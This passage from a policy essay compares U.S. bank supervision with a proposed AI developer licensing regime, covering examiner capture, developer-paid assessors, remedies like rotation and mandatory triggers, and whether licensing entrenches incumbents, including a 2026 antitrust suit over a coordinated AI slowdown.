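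Bowman argues that examiners were spending too much time on procedures and not enough on dangers that can bring down a bank. This is fair criticism of examiners who collect dozens of minor findings. But the same limit, requiring examiners to show likely financial harm, would work badly for AI, where weak procedures may be the only warning before a catastrophe. Under that limit, examiners might have been unable to object to OpenAI's untested assumption that a model had no internet access.

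The changes also show how much an administration can alter supervision without changing the statute. Congress could protect an AI supervisor's budget by funding the agency through license fees, but making an unwilling agency use its powers would be much harder.

### Which pressures would be stronger in AI?

Pay would be a bigger problem than in banking. A researcher who could earn millions of dollars a year at a developer might earn far less as an examiner. Only a handful of employers would pay well afterward, and the examiner might have to criticize one of them every month. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that the ability to test frontier models is increasingly concentrated in private companies.

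With so few firms, the agency could also become financially dependent on each of them. Before the bank Washington Mutual failed in 2008, it provided 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. If six AI developers paid equal license fees, each would provide about 17 percent. American banks can sometimes switch to another regulator. The danger would be smaller if AI developers couldn't, but they could still threaten to move work abroad.

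Rivalry with China could make AI supervisors more lenient, as local unemployment does with state bank examiners. An official who delayed a model might expect to be blamed if a Chinese company then took the lead. The harm from releasing it too early would be less certain, and might come years later, when someone else held the job.

The government is also a customer. If the military relied on a model, its commanders might object to an order that took the model out of service. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department suggests that the government can turn against a supplier that refuses its terms. A supervisor that didn't report to any department buying the models could more easily resist both kinds of pressure.

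Politics has already disrupted the Commerce Department's center for testing AI. Kahn reports in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that the administration replaced its first choice to lead the center because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned in July after about three months. Barring everyone who has worked for a developer would reduce one conflict of interest but also exclude many of the people who understand the models best.

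AI examiners would have one advantage over bank examiners. A bank's loans may take years to go bad, but an examiner with access to a model can repeat the company's tests the same day. The supervisor would then rely less on the company's figures, but just as much on its account of how it trained the model.

### Assessors the developer chooses and pays

Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could switch to a more generous agency. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Poor models and a nationwide fall in house prices contributed to the downgrades, so they don't prove that payment corrupted the ratings.

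An older comparison better isolates the effect of who pays for the rating. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average. After it began charging the companies in 1974, its ratings rose to about the level of Moody's.

The best evidence on a remedy comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, that Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

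The FRONTIER Act guards against lenient assessments mainly by licensing assessors and requiring them to report to the government and the developer at the same time. An assessor can lose its license over a bad verification, which should discourage carelessness but could also discourage it from admitting a mistake.

Developers would still choose their own assessors, and with so few developers in the top tier, an assessor that lost one customer might lose a large share of its income. The experience in Gujarat suggests that the government should assign the assessors, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have another team repeat some of their tests. But judging whether a model is dangerous is much harder than measuring smoke, so repeating the tests would settle fewer disputes.

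An industry-funded regulator can have similar problems even if no single company chooses it. Kahn describes complaints that FINRA, the brokers' regulator, imposes fines so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted, FINRA labeled none, although a consulting firm identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. That firm advises people in securities disputes, so it may be stricter than most. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not fund whoever writes the standards.

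### What the evidence says about remedies

**Rotation.** Moving examiners between companies could limit their sympathy for the companies they supervise, but they would know each one less well. Encouragingly, the outside examiners who visited the Dallas region in 1986 stopped the growth in risk even though they knew little about the thrifts there. A supervisor of AI developers could keep a permanent team at each one and bring in outsiders for one major review a year.

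**Cooling-off periods.** American law already makes many senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can join a bank they supervised. There is little evidence that this makes examiners stricter. A long ban on all AI work would deter recruits because their skills would be out of date by the time it ended. A one-year ban on joining a developer they had examined, perhaps with pay, would be more reasonable.

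A second agency helps only if it can act on its own. The study of federal and state examiners found that alternating between them was more lenient than having the stricter one examine every time. At Washington Mutual, the main supervisor resisted the deposit insurer's efforts to be stricter. If two agencies supervised AI developers, neither should be able to cancel the other's findings.

Horizontal reviews, which compare the same practice across firms, could also counter examiners' sympathy for the developer they supervise by showing them that a practice they have come to accept there is unusual elsewhere. These reviews would take few resources with only six firms, but nobody has measured how much they reduce leniency.

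**Published findings.** In their review of research on bank supervision, Hirtle and Kovner conclude that investors learn from what supervisors disclose, but that the effect of disclosure is hard to separate from that of other changes. So there is little evidence on whether publishing AI developers' overdue findings would make their supervisor stricter.

**Mandatory triggers.** After the savings and loan crisis, Congress created prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take stronger measures as a bank's capital falls. They must generally close a bank within 90 days once its capital falls to 2 percent of its assets. Yet Correia and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had faced prompt corrective action first. Silicon Valley Bank never triggered it, because accounting rules let the bank leave large losses on its bonds out of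 its capital.

An AI trigger should therefore depend on a measure that reveals trouble early and is hard for the company to adjust. Suppose a developer still hasn't fixed a serious security weakness 60 days after its deadline. The law could bar it from starting another large training run unless the head of the agency signed a public waiver. The agency could still be lenient, but a named official would have to defend the decision.

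Such a rule could backfire if examiners avoided it by classifying serious weaknesses as minor. Examiners from another team could check a sample of these classifications each year.

### When supervision is excessive or arbitrary

Strict supervisors can waste a company's time or punish it for no good reason. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, reports an average of more than 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it. It says that a quarter duplicate requests from other agencies, and that the burden drives away experts who can easily find work in other industries. An AI developer's safety staff could also leave if they spent most of their time answering examiners.

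Arbitrary ratings do wider harm. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) reports that banks that got tougher examiners raised capital and cut lending for years, and that some cut lending simply because they couldn't predict what examiners would do. A developer in the same position might delay a useful model, or avoid a new safety technique because its examiner preferred the old one.

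Stricter supervision doesn't always reduce useful activity. Granja and Leuz, in *The Death of a Regulator*, studied banks that came under stricter supervision after Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. These banks increased their small business lending by roughly 10 percent. The increase came mostly from banks with enough capital, and especially from those that had improved their management. The banks that cut lending under strict examiners in 2008 were in a severe crisis, which may explain some of the difference.

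Removing examiners' discretion altogether would also make supervision worse. *Weighted Noise* found that examiners' ratings predicted a bank's later problems better than a simple formula using only hard data. It also found that moderately limiting the weight of subjective judgments made the ratings more accurate. Campbell, in *Examiner discretion takes center stage in CAMELS debate*, describes a proposal to judge a bank's governance partly against benchmarks for executive pay and board membership.

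There are too few AI developers for benchmarks of that kind to be reliable. The supervisor could instead have two examiners rate the same evidence before seeing each other's ratings. If one rated a developer's security strong and the other rated it deficient, they would have to explain the disagreement to a third examiner before the supervisor restricted or cleared the developer.

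## Would licensing protect the companies already at the frontier?

Supervisors can be lenient with the developers they already license and still keep new ones out. Critics of licensing expect this, and some think it explains why AI companies ask for regulation. The history of American banking suggests that the danger is real but hard to measure, because other things also keep newcomers out.

### How a license can keep competitors out

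The simplest barrier is a fixed cost. *The Dodd-Frank Act and Small Bank Creation* (Ruhl, 2019) cites several researchers who argue that the cost of complying with banking rules depends little on a bank's size. Hiring one more person to deal with a new law is a trivial expense for a bank with 5,000 staff but a significant one for a bank with ten.

Delay also costs newcomers money. While a new developer waits for a decision, it has to pay its researchers and rent chips, and its licensed competitors keep selling.

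Incumbents can also influence the standards. Their engineers know the most about testing frontier models, so officials will ask them for advice and may require whatever those companies already do. Sometimes the influence is cruder, as in 1980, when American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the association that writes the country's model electrical code and defeated a proposal to allow plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law.

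Finally, a license becomes valuable property when officials limit how many exist. New York City's taxi permits sold for more than $1 million each in 2014, then lost most of their value as Uber and Lyft drivers carried passengers without them. In his Brookings article, Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, describes how scarce broadcasting licenses created near-monopolies that turned their wealth into political power. AI licenses would not be scarce if every company that met the published criteria could get one. Wheeler also doubts that AI licensing could keep out those without a license, because people can download open models and use them without permission, much as pirate radio stations broadcast illegally.

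The cost of computing is a separate barrier to entry. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten frontier developers in the United States in 2025, when none needed a license.

### Why Americans stopped opening banks

From 1976 to 2009, Americans opened an average of more than 130 new banks a year. From 2010 to 2015, they opened four in total. Many people blamed the regulation that followed the financial crisis, especially the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

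Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, tested this explanation with data on nearly every American county. They modeled how the number of new banks depended on local population and income, interest rates, and each major change in banking law. Low interest rates hurt new banks more than older ones, because older banks still have loans made when rates were higher.

Their model estimates 136 new banks in 2006, close to the actual 145. Given the weak economy and low interest rates of 2013, but without the changes in banking after 2010, it estimates 34. So about 75 percent of the decline would have happened without new regulation.

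The changes after 2010 could explain much more than the other 25 percent. With those changes and the healthy economy of 2006, the model predicts only nine new banks, a fall of 94 percent. The 75 and 94 percent add up to more than 100 because many people had both reasons not to open a bank. The changes after 2010 included new regulation, but also a greater fear of risk and the unusual effects of interest rates near zero. Adams and Gramlich couldn't separate these, so they conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from 0 to 93 percent of the decline.

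*Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott and Sablik, 2015) noted that the model, taken literally, predicts almost no new banks even after a full economic recovery. That prediction was nearly right, since Americans opened fewer than seven banks a year on average from 2010 to 2024, even though interest rates rose above 5 percent in 2023.

Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, attribute the shortage of new banks mostly to technology, because online banking lets an established bank serve distant towns that once needed their own. They estimate that a large cut in both regulation and the capital a new bank needs would add only 13 banks a year, though another figure in the article is five to six. Their measure of regulation is crude because it counts the pages of federal rules published each year for the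 whole economy. Spending on information technology also grew over the decades they studied, so its estimated effect may include the effects of other gradual changes.

*The Impact of the Dodd–Frank Act on Small U.S. Banks* finds a much larger role for regulation. Using a simulation of how banks balance risk against return, it estimates that regulation explains about 70 percent of the collapse since 2010. This doesn't necessarily contradict Adams and Gramlich, since the effects of regulation and a weak economy can overlap. The simulation also suggests that compliance costs push small banks to take more risk, which would be a bad side effect in AI.

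A change in the rules for new banks offers a rough test. In 2009 the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, extended the period in which new banks faced higher capital requirements and more frequent examinations from three years to seven. It restored the three-year period in 2016, but that was clearly not enough to return approvals to their earlier level. According to the OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026), the OCC approved only seven new national banks in the three years after the change, compared with 47 in 2006 alone.

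The attitude of officials may matter more. The OCC received one application in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 22 in 2026 through August 5, by which time it had approved 14 that year. Companies are hurrying to get approved while President Trump is in office, according to Bank Director's *Applicants Race to Secure National Bank Charters* (2026). Interest rates fell over this period, which should have discouraged applicants. But friendlier officials have so far attracted cryptocurrency companies more than small lenders. KPMG found that roughly two-thirds of the 2025 applications were for trust banks, which hold assets for customers and don't take deposits or lend. Only four traditional community banks opened in the first half of 2026, after three in all of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

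### The charge of self-interest

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for rules that would let a few companies control AI. Hassabis said he disagreed. When Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, he said he did not want to slow down startups or open-source developers. Wheeler was unconvinced and, in an article published by Brookings, called a license "inherently an anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment". Google, Meta and Microsoft all give money to Brookings.

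David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to capture regulators and of harming startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that startups were among the company's most important customers and that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller firms.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, makes a more careful case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere but calls the plan for slowing AI "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". The plan, made while Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, would have the government require every developer to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Karpf wants regulation that the government enforces, and he agrees with Lina Khan, a former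 head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

Whether a slowdown would help Anthropic depends on how the slowdown is designed. A limit on the capability of any model would hold back the leaders and let other companies catch up, while a limit on each company's rate of improvement would keep them in their present order, which would suit a company in the lead.

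The companies' lobbying also doesn't clearly support the accusation that they want licensing to keep out competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 bill aimed at developers of the most expensive models. They may favor regulation in general but oppose any bill that would cost them money, so their support for a licensing agency is weak evidence of whether the agency would be good for the public.

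### The antitrust suit

On September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they accuse the companies of making an illegal agreement, largely on September 12. That day Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

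They also point to a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July. It described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a worldwide effort. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

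None of the companies had responded to the suit by the next day, but two of their leaders had already discussed the legal risk. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover some conversations about safety. Altman had said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver before starting work.

Public statements of support alone don't prove an agreement, so the subscribers will need evidence that the companies made commitments to each other. If they find it, safety may be a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. By contrast, the Court has protected joint lobbying for new laws since 1961, even when the lobbyists hope to hurt a competitor.

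A licensing agency could impose the same limit on every developer without any agreement between them. Antitrust law therefore pushes the companies to ask the government for rules, and their critics distrust such requests.

### Do high thresholds spare small firms?

Supporters of licensing often reply that it would cover only the largest companies. A threshold of $1 billion in annual spending would exempt nearly every startup. The burden would fall hardest on a company that had just crossed the threshold.

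The table is an illustration with invented costs. It compares a full license with a lighter one for newcomers.

| Annual cost | Full license | Lighter license |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe insurance, at 8 percent of the policy limit | $40 million | $8 million |
| Fee for examiners | $5 million | Waived |
| Staff to keep records and answer examiners, at $600,000 each | $30 million | $9 million |
| Extra security | $25 million | $25 million |
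| Total | $100 million | $42 million |
| Share of a $1 billion developer's spending | 10 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Share of a $50 billion developer's spending | 0.2 percent | Not eligible |

The full license would take 50 times as large a share of the smaller developer's budget. If the larger developer had $50 billion of revenue, it could recover the cost by raising its prices 0.2 percent. That increase would be easier to make if licensing had discouraged even one competitor.

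Delay could cost the newcomer more than compliance would. At its usual rate, it would spend about $330 million during a 120-day wait, more than three years of compliance costs.

A license costing $100 million a year would hardly deter a company trying to reach the frontier, since it would already need many billions for computing. But the computing needed to match an existing model gets cheaper quickly, and a license might not. If lawmakers lowered the threshold to $100 million to cover small companies with dangerous models, a full license would double the costs of a company at the threshold. The promise to spare small firms therefore holds only if the threshold stays high, and there are sound safety reasons to lower it.

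A firm just below the licensing threshold has a reason to stay there. Suppose a developer spends $990 million a year and wants to spend another $20 million on research. Crossing the threshold would raise the cost of that research to $120 million. The developer might stop growing, hide some of its spending in another company, or sell itself to a competitor that already has a license. If it stayed below the threshold, examiners would not see its models.

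Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found that some banks kept their assets just under the levels at which the Dodd-Frank Act imposed extra rules. The researchers estimated what the rules cost from how much banks bunched below those levels. The costs were substantial but significantly lower than banks' own estimates, so an AI regulator should check developers' complaints about costs against their financial accounts.

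### Making room for newcomers

Tiered duties, like those in the FRONTIER Act, are the most direct remedy for fixed costs. They would work better if they grew in small steps, perhaps between $500 million and $2 billion of spending, so that no single step was worth avoiding. Some duties can't shrink with the company. Both columns of the table include $25 million for security because the threat of theft doesn't depend on how much the developer spent on the model.

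A provisional license would help with delay, which may be the larger problem. Since 2013 Britain has let a new bank open under restrictions, usually with no more than £50,000 of deposits in total, while it finishes hiring staff and building its systems. Monzo, an online bank, got a restricted license in August 2016 and a full one the following April. An AI regulator could similarly let a newcomer train models and test them internally, but not release them, while it arranged insurance and filled senior posts. The newcomer would need good security before it started training.

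American regulators also give new banks conditional approval. Eighteen groups had conditional approval or had applied for a charter, according to American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?*. The FDIC's seven-year rule shows that special treatment for newcomers can become an extra burden, so a provisional license should have a fixed end date.

Deadlines for decisions help less than they seem to, because applicants can spend months completing an application before a deadline applies. The OCC says that it has often decided within 120 days of receiving a complete application, according to ICBA's *OCC prioritizes de novo banks* (2026). In August 2026 the FDIC announced a faster, two-phase review, but applicants will have to prepare much more before they file, according to Skadden's *Bank Charter Update* (2026). An AI law should limit how long officials can take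 to tell applicants what is missing, as well as how long they can take to decide. If officials miss a deadline, the application shouldn't be approved automatically, but the applicant could ask a court to order a decision.

Shared testing facilities would spare each newcomer from hiring specialists in biological weapons or cyberattacks, who are scarce and may need security clearances. A public laboratory could charge every developer the same price per test. It would need excellent security because it would hold several companies' unreleased models, and it would have to serve developers in the order they applied so that large ones couldn't pay to go first.

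None of this would stop incumbents from writing standards that suit themselves. To guard against that, the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department could publish a review of each draft standard, explaining who proposed it, which companies already meet it and whether a newcomer could get the same result more cheaply. A rule that every developer must build a central shutdown system like OpenAI's would fail this review, but a rule that only set a time limit for stopping a model would probably pass.

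The reviewers should advise but not have a veto, because some safety standards are expensive for good reasons. Britain's main bank regulator has had a similar order of priorities since 2014. It must try to help competition, but only in ways that fit its first duty of keeping banks sound.
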